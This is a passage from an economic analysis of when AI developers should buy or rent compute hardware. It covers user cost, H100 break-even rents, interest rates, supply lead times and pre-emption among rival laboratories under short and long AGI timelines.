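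But this limits how early a company should start a run, and the company can own chips long before then. It can use them for experiments or for customers, then switch them to the new model eight or nine months before the release date.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 test of the theory, found little sign that developers had timed their purchases this way. Of 95 training runs with usable data, the longest lasted six months, which was within every version of the limit except the strictest. But the average run used a GPU model that was two and a half years old, so it got only about half the performance per dollar then available. For the runs that used the most compute, the average age was three years. New chips came out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often wouldn't have given developers better ones. In a reply, an Epoch researcher defended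 the limit as an upper bound but thought developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

### Money that arrives every year

The slacking argument assumes that the buyer purchases hardware only once. Frenkel called his version of this assumption, that nobody upgrades the machine, somewhat unrealistic. It is very unrealistic for AI companies, which order chips continually.

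Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer with a fixed sum should spend it all at once, even if it could split the sum, because one moment gives the most computing per dollar before the deadline. If more money arrives after that moment, the developer should spend it on chips immediately and can add them to the work in progress. In their model, growing budgets shorten the best run from 3.6 years to 9.1 months if the developer has to choose all the hardware at the start. If it can add chips later, the best run is 3.6 years again, because the developer no longer has to delay the start to have more to spend.

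To see how much this weakens the case for waiting, suppose L receives the same sum at the start of every year and the job would take ten years on the first year's chips alone. If L spends each sum as it comes, the job finishes after 3.2 years. Waiting helps most if L holds the first sum for about eight months, and even then the job finishes only five days sooner. Chips bought later do most of the computation, so the date of the first purchase hardly matters.

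Waiting still helps if the job is so big that AGI is ten years away even under the best plan. L would then save each year's money until two and a half years before AGI. But spending the money as it comes in each year would delay AGI by only about a year. With a single purchase, buying today instead of at the best moment would have delayed it by 40 years.

### Half-finished work

The formula counts only the finishing date, so a 90% complete calculation has no more value than one that nobody has started. But a partly trained AI model can already be useful. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI automation, treats training as a continuous process, partly because developers can release early versions of a model while training continues.

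For the single purchase and the ten-year job, an L who buys today stays ahead of an L who waits three and a half years until the better chips catch up, about four years and seven months from now. If a partly trained model is useful to customers or researchers, that lead favours buying early, as does any income the chips earn. How much the lead matters depends on how the model's value grows with training. A model with a third of the planned training may be nearly as useful as the finished one, or it may lack the ability that would make it AGI.

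### Algorithms and experience

Algorithmic progress is another reason to delay a run whose method is fixed at the start. Its effect on when to buy chips is less clear. *GATE* distinguishes better hardware, which helps only those who buy it, from better software, which raises the output of every chip, including those already installed.

Suppose algorithms triple in efficiency each year, as in Epoch's later estimate, and L can apply each improvement to work already under way. With a single purchase today, the ten-year job takes about two years and three months. Waiting 11 months to buy would let L finish only about seven weeks sooner, because better algorithms already provide most of the speed-up that better chips would have. If the requirement were big enough to put AGI ten years away even with this progress, a long wait would again be better, but it would save around three years, far less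 than the 40 years without progress in algorithms.

But somebody has to discover those algorithms, and the slacking argument assumes that a buyer learns nothing by starting early. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It estimates that several important advances bring much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. One is the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such an advance can look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory without much computing may not recognise it. L might then wait three and a half years and still lack the methods the job requires.

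This objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress favoured large runs, but suggests that developers may have found algorithms of that kind because they kept adding computing. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that a new algorithm helps equally at every scale. It considers the alternative but leaves measuring the effect of scale to future work. A buyer who waits can also copy some of what other developers discover, if those developers publish it or their employees change jobs.

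### An unknown requirement

All these calculations assume that N is known. Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, or whether more computing would be enough without a new idea.

Suppose a buyer who can make only one purchase thinks a job is equally likely to need two or ten years on today's chips. The finishing date in the formula rises linearly with N, so the buyer can minimise the expected finishing date by using the average, six years, which gives a delay of 2.2 years. If the job turns out to need ten years on today's chips, the buyer finishes after 6.4 years, about five months later than with the best plan for that case. If it turns out to need two, the buyer finishes after three years instead of the two it would have taken by buying immediately.

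The average is therefore a sensible guide only if a year's delay matters equally in both cases. A buyer who would lose far more by being late in the two-year case should buy sooner than the formula implies, even if both cases seem equally likely.

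## When one more chip pays for itself

Unlike the computer in the slacking argument, most AI chips earn money or produce useful results as they run. Waiting for cheaper hardware therefore makes sense only if a year of hardware progress is worth more than a year of using the chip.

### Buying today or in a year

Suppose a company has enough money for one chip at price p. If it buys today, the chip brings in R dollars over the year after power and upkeep. If it waits, the money earns interest at a rate r, and the price of the same amount of computing falls by a fraction g. The company also avoids a year of wear, which would have cost it a fraction δ of the chip. It should therefore buy now if:

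R > (r + δ + g) × p

After that year, the company has the same amount of computing under both plans, so what happens later doesn't affect the comparison. Economists call the right-hand side the chip's user cost.

The economist Dale Jorgenson built a theory of investment on this idea in 1963. Course notes from City College Kolkata give his formula as c = q(δ + r) − q̇, where q is the price of the equipment, δ is the rate at which it wears out, r is the interest rate, and q̇ is the rate at which the price changes. Jorgenson then assumed that price changes were transitory and dropped the last term, which is usually the largest for AI chips. His full formula also adjusts for taxes, as does the 1967 version by Robert Hall and Jorgenson, derived in JHU Econ's *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*.

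In Jorgenson's theory, a firm keeps adding equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover its user cost. HET Website's *Jorgensen's Optimization Theory* explains that investment then responds to changes in user cost, output and the price of that output. A company can use this rule to decide how many chips to own. For example, an AI company's first thousand chips might serve its best-paying customers, while the next thousand might run experiments of doubtful value. In that case, it should buy the first thousand now and wait to buy the rest.

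A company that needs computing for only a year can also rent it. Renting now and buying later is cheaper if the rental price is below the user cost. If it is higher, owning is cheaper, and even a company without work for the chip could profit by renting it out.

### What an H100 has to earn

This example assumes an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, 10% interest and 5% wear. Epoch AI measured 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar, which means that the price of equivalent computing falls by 33% over twelve months. At any given moment, the price is falling at a rate of 40% a year. The total is smaller than the rate because each month's fall starts from a lower price. A buyer who can buy on any day should use the 40% rate.

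The user cost is then 55% of $26,000, or $14,300 a year. If the chip runs around the clock, it has to earn $1.63 an hour after power and upkeep. If hardware weren't improving at all, $0.45 an hour would be enough.

| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | g | User cost per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $3,900 | $0.45 |
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | 6% | $5,400 | $0.62 |
| 36% (low end of Epoch's interval) | 31% | $11,900 | $1.36 |
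| 49% (Epoch's estimate) | 40% | $14,300 | $1.63 |
| 66% (high end) | 51% | $17,100 | $1.95 |
| 100% (after Blackwell arrived) | 69% | $21,900 | $2.50 |

These are rates on the day of purchase. The required income falls during the year as computing gets cheaper, so the total for the first year is closer to $12,000 than to $14,300. A chip that sits idle 30% of the time has to earn $2.33 for each hour it runs.

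The H100 is also an old chip. By Epoch's figures, a GB300 gave 2.33 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at the end of 2025, so a buyer who could get one needed only about $0.70 an hour for the same computing.

### The server, the network and the power

An accelerator needs a server, a network and electricity to be useful. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of a server with eight H100s at about $190,000 ($23,750 per GPU) for a very large buyer, and at $250,000 ($31,250 per GPU) with networking, storage and other items. The per-GPU price of the server alone is lower than Epoch's price for the bare accelerator, so either the largest buyers get good discounts or the two estimates disagree.

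At 55% a year, the user cost on $31,250 is $1.96 an hour. The energy and cost figures in the same article imply that each GPU draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Epoch uses an average electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the power costs about 15 cents an hour.

The building costs more than the electricity. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The totals in Epoch's cost model imply that very roughly $14 billion of the upfront cost is for the building and its power equipment, or about 30 cents an hour for an H100. An H100 therefore has to bring in about $2.40 an hour to cover its costs, excluding staff. If the network and storage don't get cheaper each year as the server does, the figure is about $2.10.

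Cost models usually give lower figures because they test only whether a chip will ever repay its price. Epoch AI counts 24% of the price of servers and networks as a cost each year, which is enough to repay the purchase with interest if the equipment earns the same amount every year until it is retired. For a $26,000 chip this is $0.71 an hour. The user-cost rule is stricter because it requires buying now to be better than buying later, and a chip that repays its price can still be a worse purchase than next year's chip. Obsolescence also affects the cost models, through the chip's assumed lifetime. In Epoch's main estimate, the whole data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

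Rents can rise above or fall below the user cost within weeks. Patel and Nishball put the full upfront cost of a rack of 72 GB200s at about $3.9 million, or $54,200 per GPU. At a user cost of 55% a year, that is $3.40 an hour before power and the building. The spot price of the closely related B200 was well below that in early March 2026 and well above it six weeks later. A buyer who went by the day's rent would have decided to wait in March and to buy in April. If a company can sign customers for a year or more, the price in those contracts is a better measure of R than the spot price.

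### Two buyers who waited for Blackwell

The period from late 2023 to late 2025 tests the rule well because hardware improved a lot and rents fell. An H100 cost $30,000 in late 2023. By late 2025, a GB300 gave about 2.8 times as much performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, so the same computing power cost about $11,200.

A buyer who spent $30,000 on an H100 in late 2023 could instead have waited and earned 10% annual interest, which would have turned the money into $36,300 by late 2025. After two years of wear at 5% a year, the H100's computing power was worth about $10,100 at late-2025 prices. To match waiting, the H100 therefore had to earn the difference, about $26,200. Because income received during the two years also earns interest, it needed to earn $1.36 an hour.

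Including the rest of the system raises the break-even income. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) prices a standard eight-GPU server at $270,000. Adding the later estimate for networking and storage makes the whole system about 38% more expensive than the accelerators alone. If that proportion also held for the buyer who waited, and power and the building cost the same as before, the break-even income was about $2.30 an hour.

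An owner who signed a two-year contract at the 2023 rate of about $4.70 an hour earned roughly twice the break-even income and came out about $40,000 per GPU ahead of the buyer who waited. This owner would still have come out ahead if the H100 had been worthless by the end of 2025, because the break-even income would then have been about $3.00. An owner who rented out the same GPU month by month did much worse. If the rent fell from $4.70 to $2.00 in the first year and to $1.70 by the end of the second, it averaged $2.60, and the GPU had to be rented out almost 90% of the time just to match waiting.

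For someone choosing in late 2024, waiting was clearly better. An H100 cost $28,000, and the GB300 was a year away. To justify buying, the accelerator alone had to earn $2.20 an hour over that year, and the whole system about $3.50. But Measured AI's *Neoclouds* reports that a one-year H100 contract paid about $1.95 an hour in May 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's index. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) had already called it a buyers' market in March. They wrote that they had predicted the cooling in December 2023, so a well-informed buyer could have known the risk.

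Following the rule would have led to the right decision both times, even using only an average g of 40%. In late 2023 it required about $3.00 an hour for the whole system, and rents were above $4.50. In late 2024 it required about $2.90, and rents were near $2.00. Two decisions are a small test, though, and the second buyer might have been able to get a GB200 instead.

Peak performance also only roughly measures what buyers got by waiting. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks because the software was immature and the hardware unreliable, though they expected considerable improvement by the end of the year. Buyers who already had H100s got more out of them as the software improved. In one benchmark, training speed on the same 128 H100s rose by 57% during 2024.

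The new chips had a much larger advantage in serving customers. In one SemiAnalysis comparison at the same numerical precision, the best GB300 configuration produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 configuration. Even if a GB300 costs twice as much to own, it would produce more than eight times as many tokens per dollar. A company that planned to run a chatbot therefore had a stronger reason to wait than the factor of 2.8 implies, if it could do without the capacity in the meantime.

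### Just before a new chip and just after

The two dates give opposite answers largely because hardware improves in jumps. In the table above, an H100 must earn $0.62 an hour to pay for itself when performance per dollar grows by 6% a year, and $2.50 when it doubles in a year. The worst time to buy is just before a much better chip goes on sale, and the best is just after, when the next jump is furthest away.

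Economists studied the choice between buying and waiting long before AI chips. Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers of a new technology think about when the next improvement will come and how large it will be. In *On technological expectations* (1983), he says that a delay that looks irrational often makes sense given the improvements buyers expect. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) models how firms decide whether to adopt a technology when they expect better versions, and finds empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

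Balcer and Lippman (1984) made the argument mathematical in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*. In their model, a firm expects several improvements but doesn't know when they will come, and it revises its expectations as time passes. The firm buys the best technology available once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. After a long time without an improvement, the firm may also expect less from waiting (in terms of user cost, it lowers its estimate of g) and buy a product it once rejected, even though the product hasn't changed.

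So a company with old A100s would have had more reason to buy H100s than a company that already owned H100s. If Nvidia's next chip were badly delayed, both might order the current one instead of waiting.

### A chip that earns nothing until AGI

Now suppose that chips earn nothing until AGI arrives and become very valuable that day, and that buyers know the date and can get chips instantly. Then even S, who expects AGI in two years, should wait until that day to buy, as long as chip prices keep falling until then.

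But S should wait until the day itself, and so should L. R is zero until then, while the user cost is 55% of the price every year. If the buyer waits T years, the price of a given amount of computing falls at rate g and the money set aside for it earns interest at rate r, so the cost in today's money is:

p × e^(−(r + g)T)

With r + g at 50%, the factor is 0.37 for S and 0.007 for L. If each waited until the day AGI arrived, compute that costs $26,000 today would cost S about $9,600 in today's money and L about $175. Buying early wastes less of S's money than of L's, but it wastes money for both. Even someone who expected AGI in a month would save about 4% by waiting.

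The same is true if chips earn money before AGI, because the rule doesn't include an AGI date. If one more chip would bring in $20,000 this year, both S and L should buy it, and if it would bring in $10,000, both should wait. Even if S expects enormous profits in 2028, S can wait until then to buy the chips that would earn them. Short timelines are a reason to buy now only if they change one of the numbers in the rule or if the buyer can't count on getting chips at the last moment. Delivery delays, rivals and an uncertain AGI date can each make a last-moment purchase impossible.

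Research is the most obvious way timelines could change R. Suppose a laboratory could buy 100,000 H100s, whose user cost is $1.43 billion a year for the accelerators alone, and that a year of experiments on them would bring AGI forward by one month. The laboratory would then gain an extra month of AGI profits. At 10% interest, a dollar of those profits is worth $0.82 today to S and $0.37 to L. The purchase would be worthwhile for S if AGI profits exceeded about $21 billion a year, and for L if they exceeded about $47 billion.

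So S values the same experiments about 2.2 times as highly as L because they pay off sooner. This gives S a reason to buy more chips, but not an overwhelming one, since a laboratory that expects hundreds of billions a year from AGI would buy on either timeline. L may also be able to run the experiments a few years later on much cheaper chips and still bring AGI forward by the same month, depending on whether later research builds on the results.

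### Whether old chips would gain or lose value

Expecting AGI could also change g. If AGI made computing so valuable that chipmakers couldn't keep up with demand, an old chip might sell for more than it cost. If S buys a chip today and leaves it idle, its price has to rise by about 35% in two years to cover interest and wear. On the usual trend, the price of equivalent computing would more than halve in that time, so S would have to sell the chip for about three times the trend price. L's idle chip, if it still worked after ten years, would have to sell for 4.5 times what it cost, or about 245 times the trend price.

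The date matters a lot here. S can imagine a shortage that triples the price of computing, and H100 rents in 2026 showed how quickly prices can rise. L would need a far more extreme shortage. But S profits only if other buyers don't expect the shortage. If they did, they would order chips too, and sellers would raise prices before S had bought any.

Rising demand has already kept old chips useful. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier because better models make its tokens more valuable (2ooks, *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute*, 2026). The research firm Alpine Macro took a similar view, pointing out that newer software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first (Fortune, 2025). If AGI could run on an H100, that chip might do the work of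 a well-paid professional.

Owners will keep every old chip running if chips are scarce and electricity isn't. If electricity is scarce, though, an old chip takes up power that a better one could use. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a data centre short of power may replace chips that still work, and that an H100's resale value approaches zero once its output sells for less than the cost of its electricity and cooling. Given SemiAnalysis's factor of 17, a GB300 would produce more than five times as many tokens per watt as an H100 even if it drew three times as much power. In a power shortage, old chips would therefore lose most of their value just when computing became most valuable, unless their owner had power to spare.

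AI could also speed up the design of new chips. If g doubled to 80%, the H100's user cost would rise from $1.63 to $2.82 an hour, and buyers would have more reason to wait. This is speculative, and a better design still has to be manufactured before it can lower costs. S would be more exposed to this risk than L in the next few years, because S expects chip-designing AI much sooner. Better software doesn't penalise early buyers in the same way, since it also speeds up the chips they already own.

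### Interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting AGI should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest. In support, they find that higher growth expectations have accompanied higher long-term real rates.

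Higher interest rates would be a reason to buy later. Each percentage point of interest adds $260 a year to the H100's user cost, or 3 cents an hour. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as economic growth above 30% a year. In a simple model where interest rises one for one with growth, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would add 28 points to the interest rate and raise the user cost from $1.63 to $2.46 an hour.

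But that increase would mostly come later. The rule uses the interest rate for the coming year, and if investors expect a boom in 2028, that should mainly affect rates on loans that run beyond 2028. The rate also depends on what lenders expect, not on what S believes. In the post behind the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, which meant either that AGI was far off or that markets were badly underestimating it. If markets are underestimating it, S can borrow at a low rate.

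Later evidence complicates the prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. The changes were larger than chance would easily explain, and leaving out any one, two or three releases didn't remove the pattern.

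If faster AI progress raised rates, as Chow and colleagues predict, yields should have risen. In the simplest model, Andrews and Farboodi's result means investors expected slower consumption growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. But the paper also considers explanations in which growth speeds up. For example, AI might shift wealth to rich households that save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

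Maresca has modelled interest rates moving in both directions. In Maresca (2025), households save to secure a larger share of wealth after AGI, and interest rates rise well before it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper of his in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In that model, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

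For a company buying chips, the second number may matter more than the first. Few lenders would consider a loan against a warehouse of GPUs safe. If shareholders wanted a 20% return instead of the 10% assumed above, the H100's user cost would rise by 30 cents an hour, even if government bonds paid nothing. The yield changes that Andrews and Farboodi measured are tiny by comparison, since a tenth of a percentage point is worth $26 a year on a $26,000 chip.

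## Delivery delays, scarce supply and rival buyers

Buying chips on the day AGI arrives works only if a supplier can deliver them that day. A company that needs computing by date T has to order it by T minus the lead time. If delivery takes 18 months, S has to order within six months, while L has eight and a half years. Unlike in the user-cost rule, the expected date of AGI affects when to order, because a lower price later doesn't help a buyer whose chips arrive too late.

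A company can order early and still get new chips by ordering the system its supplier will be shipping in 18 months. Unless the company pays in advance, most of the user cost starts when the hardware arrives. But it gives up some freedom to change its mind in the meantime.

### How long the parts take

A data centre needs chips, memory, circuit boards, a building and power. A company can order them all at once, so the slowest one sets the opening date. In 2026 that was often the power equipment. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey which found that large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, from order to delivery. These machines lower the voltage from long-distance power lines to a level that a building can use. The largest, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144 weeks. The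 building takes about two years.

A company that ordered a typical large transformer in November 2026 would get it around the end of April 2029, about half a year after S expects AGI. S therefore has to rely on sites that somebody else started earlier. L could order the same transformer in mid-2034, if delivery times had not increased by then.

Generating electricity on site can avoid the queue for a grid connection, but not the shortage of electrical equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid projects need many of the same components as grid-connected ones. In its illustrative scenarios, supply disruptions leave roughly 7% to 31% less grid-connected capacity available by 2030 than in a case without further delays.

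Circuit boards have also become hard to get. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* (2026), summarising reporting by Nikkei Asia, describes one unnamed maker whose lead times had doubled on many products, with some orders taking up to 30 months. That figure covers only some of one company's orders, so it doesn't show the average wait. Another maker said it would fill new orders in late 2028. In April, a Broadcom director had put the wait at six months, up from six weeks.

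Samsung has warned that the memory shortage could continue until 2028. SK Hynix has warned of shortages until 2030 in high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to an AI chip, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology chief of an investment firm. Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage. But they also have a reason to expand slowly after the 2023 downturn, when SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

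| Part | Wait or expected shortage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Some orders up to 30 months | TechRadar |
| Data-centre building | About 2 years | Global Data Center Hub |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average | Global Data Center Hub |
| Largest transformers | 144 weeks on average | Global Data Center Hub |
| Memory | Shortage could last until 2028 | TechRadar |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortages may last until 2030 | TechRadar |

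A buyer who rents can avoid most of these waits if a provider has spare capacity. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that new Blackwell systems would be available in June or July, but that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. By October, bookings reached much further ahead. 고 reports for the South Korean news agency Newspim that the revenue chief of Nebius, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, expected all of the data-centre capacity due in 2027 to sell and thought 2028 might be similar. He sells that capacity, so his forecast is partly a sales pitch.

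TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, similarly expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC said demand exceeded supply even after it had checked whether customers would have the money, buildings and electricity to use the chips. It had sent its own teams to inspect power supplies and data-centre projects in the United States. TSMC's assessment is better evidence than a count of orders, because TSMC would bear the cost of building too many factories.

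### A 27-fold expansion

A company is also limited in how fast it can add capacity once deliveries begin. Suppose S and L each want 27 times the computing they have today, can at most triple it each year, and wait 18 months for the first delivery. Tripling three times gives 27, so the expansion takes three years after the first delivery, or four and a half years in all.

L can start ordering in year 5.5 and still reach the target in year 10. To reach it by year 2, S needed to start ordering two and a half years ago. If S orders now, its first new chips arrive after 18 months, which leaves half a year of growth, so by year 2 it has only about 1.7 times its present capacity.

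If M is the desired multiple and G is the most that capacity can grow in a year (3 for tripling), then:

latest starting date = T − lead time − ln(M) / ln(G)

| Lead time | Fastest growth | L must start by | S's capacity in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Tripling | Year 6.0 | 3.0 times today's |
| 1.5 years | Tripling | Year 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| 2.5 years | Tripling | Year 4.5 | No change |
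| 1 year | Doubling | Year 4.2 | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 years | Doubling | Year 3.7 | 1.4 times |
| 2.5 years | Doubling | Year 2.7 | No change |

S could make up some of the difference in a few ways. It could stop serving customers and use all its computing for research and training. If customers now use a quarter of it, research and training would then have about 2.3 times as much as today instead of 1.7 times, but S would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Better algorithms could help more, since they improve every chip S owns. S could also pay other companies to give up capacity they have reserved.

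L may have good reason to act before the five and a half years are up. It may need chips for its customers, and a plan that starts on the last possible day fails if anything goes wrong.

### How fast the industry can build

Amodei expects the computing capacity the whole industry builds to triple each year. He told Patel that it would grow from an estimated 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 to 30 or 40 in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, so the capacity built in 2029 alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He also said that Anthropic couldn't have signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, because nobody could produce that much.

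Nvidia's sales suggest slower growth in gigawatts. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% in a year. If the cost of equipping a gigawatt stays about the same and construction grows only as fast as those sales, 12.5 gigawatts in 2026 would become about 116 in 2029, well short of 300. The amount of computing could still triple each year, because sales growth of 110% combined with Epoch's 49% growth in performance per dollar gives a factor of 3.1. However, Nvidia isn't the only supplier, and rising prices account for some of its revenue growth.

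Chip factories may be the tightest limit on supply in the next few years. According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 4% to 9% a year. AI chip production can grow much faster than that for a while by taking factory space from phones and other products. But if AI chips used a tenth of TSMC's capacity, for example, and their number tripled every year, they would fill all of it in a little over two years, even if the total grew by 7% a year.

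TSMC is now expanding faster, with nearly 25 projects under construction. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC's second Arizona factory should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. An additional factory in Tainan, announced in October 2026, should follow in the first half of 2028. Chips from Tainan would still have to be packaged, built into servers and installed, so few of them would be running by the time S expects AGI. On L's timeline, suppliers have time to build several rounds of factories, if they believe the demand will last.

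### Securing power first and choosing chips last

Buyers can secure land, grid connections and transformers first, since these take the longest to get and keep their value when chips improve, and buy the chips when the site is nearly ready. This costs less than buying everything early.

Epoch's cost figures show how much this can save. Of the $38 billion needed to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre, very roughly $14 billion is for the building and its power equipment. At 10% interest, leaving that part empty costs $1.4 billion a year. If the owner also bought the $24 billion of computing equipment and left it idle, the 55% user cost from the H100 example would add about $13 billion a year, roughly nine times as much.

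L wouldn't have to build, because an option on land and a place in the grid queue cost far less than a finished site. S needs a building that already exists or is well under way, but can still choose its chips a year after securing the power if chips arrive quickly enough.

Global Data Center Hub reports that developers already order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with the electricity they will generate.

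The queue of applications for grid connections in Britain grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the increase, according to TechRadar. Developers can have good reason to apply early and ask for more than they need when waiting may mean losing access altogether. The British regulator has proposed commitment fees and progress checks to discourage applications from developers who aren't ready to build.

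A buyer could safely choose chips last when the site took longer to prepare than the chips took to arrive, because chips would still be available. If TSMC is right about 2027, a company with power but no chip order may end up with an empty building. To avoid that, it would have to reserve chips early too, preferably through a contract that fixes the delivery date but lets it choose the chip model later.

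### What a planner for the whole world would buy

Even a buyer who could meet the deadline with a late rush may do better to start earlier, because rushing raises costs. *GATE*, Epoch's model of AI automation, includes this effect. In the model, a planner runs the world economy and divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research into better chips and algorithms. The planner tries to maximise the value of everyone's present and future consumption. More computing lets AI take over a larger share of human tasks, and the resulting economic growth pays for more computing.

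The hardware wears out or becomes obsolete at 30% a year, and adding to it quickly is expensive. From *GATE*'s cost equation, the price of new computing compared with its normal price is:

price multiple = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

Here x is the computing capacity added per year as a share of what already exists. The number a sets how soon faster expansion starts to raise costs, and χ sets how steeply they rise. Epoch considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

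For example, with a = 1, χ = 3 and no wear, tripling the world's computing over two years costs 1.65 times the normal price per unit. Doing it in one year costs 2.5 times the normal price, and in six months 4.8 times. If all three plans finish on the same day, the faster ones start later, so they buy better chips on average and save some interest. But at 49% yearly progress and 10% interest, the one-year plan still costs about 20% more than the two-year plan, and the six-month plan costs about twice as much as the two-year plan, so the planner spreads the purchases out.

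This cost arises when buyers worldwide order more at once. A company buying a few thousand chips pays about the same price per chip regardless of order size, so the formula applies to S and L only if they are among the very largest buyers.

The best plan in *GATE* calls for spending heavily on AI before it produces much. Epoch's *GATE* announcement reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the announcement was published. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to developing AI. Epoch calls this result unrealistic and advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions.

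Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give an even higher figure of $25 trillion for 2025. The planner spends so much to bring full automation forward because the world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labour, and AI that could do all of it would capture much of that sum. S and L, by contrast, have so far mostly taken the date of AGI as fixed. A buyer whose own purchases bring AGI closer has an extra reason to buy early, even with a long timeline.

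Potlogea and Ho also found that initial investment in their model barely changed when they assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. When they added an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. They suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including expected regulation or taxes, the cost of robots, and errors in the model that investors can see.

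Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference seems weak, because a model whose best plan costs about 50 times what people spend may well be missing something important. The model does leave out competition, since it has only one planner.

### Why rivals buy before they are ready

In economics, pre-emption means acting early to get ahead of a rival. A company that buys compute can pre-empt others by taking supply they need or by using the extra compute to reach AGI first.

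*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that each decide when to adopt a new technology. The technology gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt it gains an advantage. Each firm wants to wait for a lower price, but also to buy just before the other. If one plans to buy in June, the other prefers May, which makes April attractive to the first. The planned date keeps moving earlier until the higher price cancels the advantage of buying first. With two firms, the threat of pre-emption therefore makes their profits equal.

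For example, suppose two laboratories will each need a cluster in two years. The cluster costs $10 billion today. If the price of the same computing falls by 33% a year and interest is 10%, waiting two years cuts the cost to $3.7 billion in today's money. If the first to buy also gains a lasting advantage worth $3 billion in today's money, each laboratory would pay up to $6.7 billion to be first. One of them therefore buys after about ten months, when the cost has fallen to that amount. It pays $3 billion more than if it had waited, so it ends up no better off than its rival. If the advantage were worth only $1 billion, one would buy about six months early. If it were worth more than $6.3 billion, one would buy today.

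But a laboratory that buys early may not keep its lead. If its rival can follow within weeks, it has paid a high price for a brief advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, and neither has a reason to adopt earlier.

AI companies buy capacity many times, so one early purchase doesn't decide which company ends up ahead. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that add capacity in several rounds while demand grows unpredictably. When demand is very volatile, the two firms invest at the same time, and that time is the best one for society. Under other conditions the timing is worse for society, and each firm's final capacity depends on the initial state of the market. The AI market is volatile, but the model has only two firms and doesn't include AGI.

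### Taking scarce supply

In a shortage, a company that orders after its rivals may find no hardware it can afford. This is the simplest reason to order earlier than necessary, and it applies even without a race to AGI.

SemiAnalysis reports that the large AI laboratories dominate rental contracts of four to five years, often for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, and that 100 megawatts can power about 48,000 GB300 chips. Smaller companies have also started signing for more than four years, and some agree to pay over 20% in advance. Sellers can now demand longer contracts and choose start dates that suit them.

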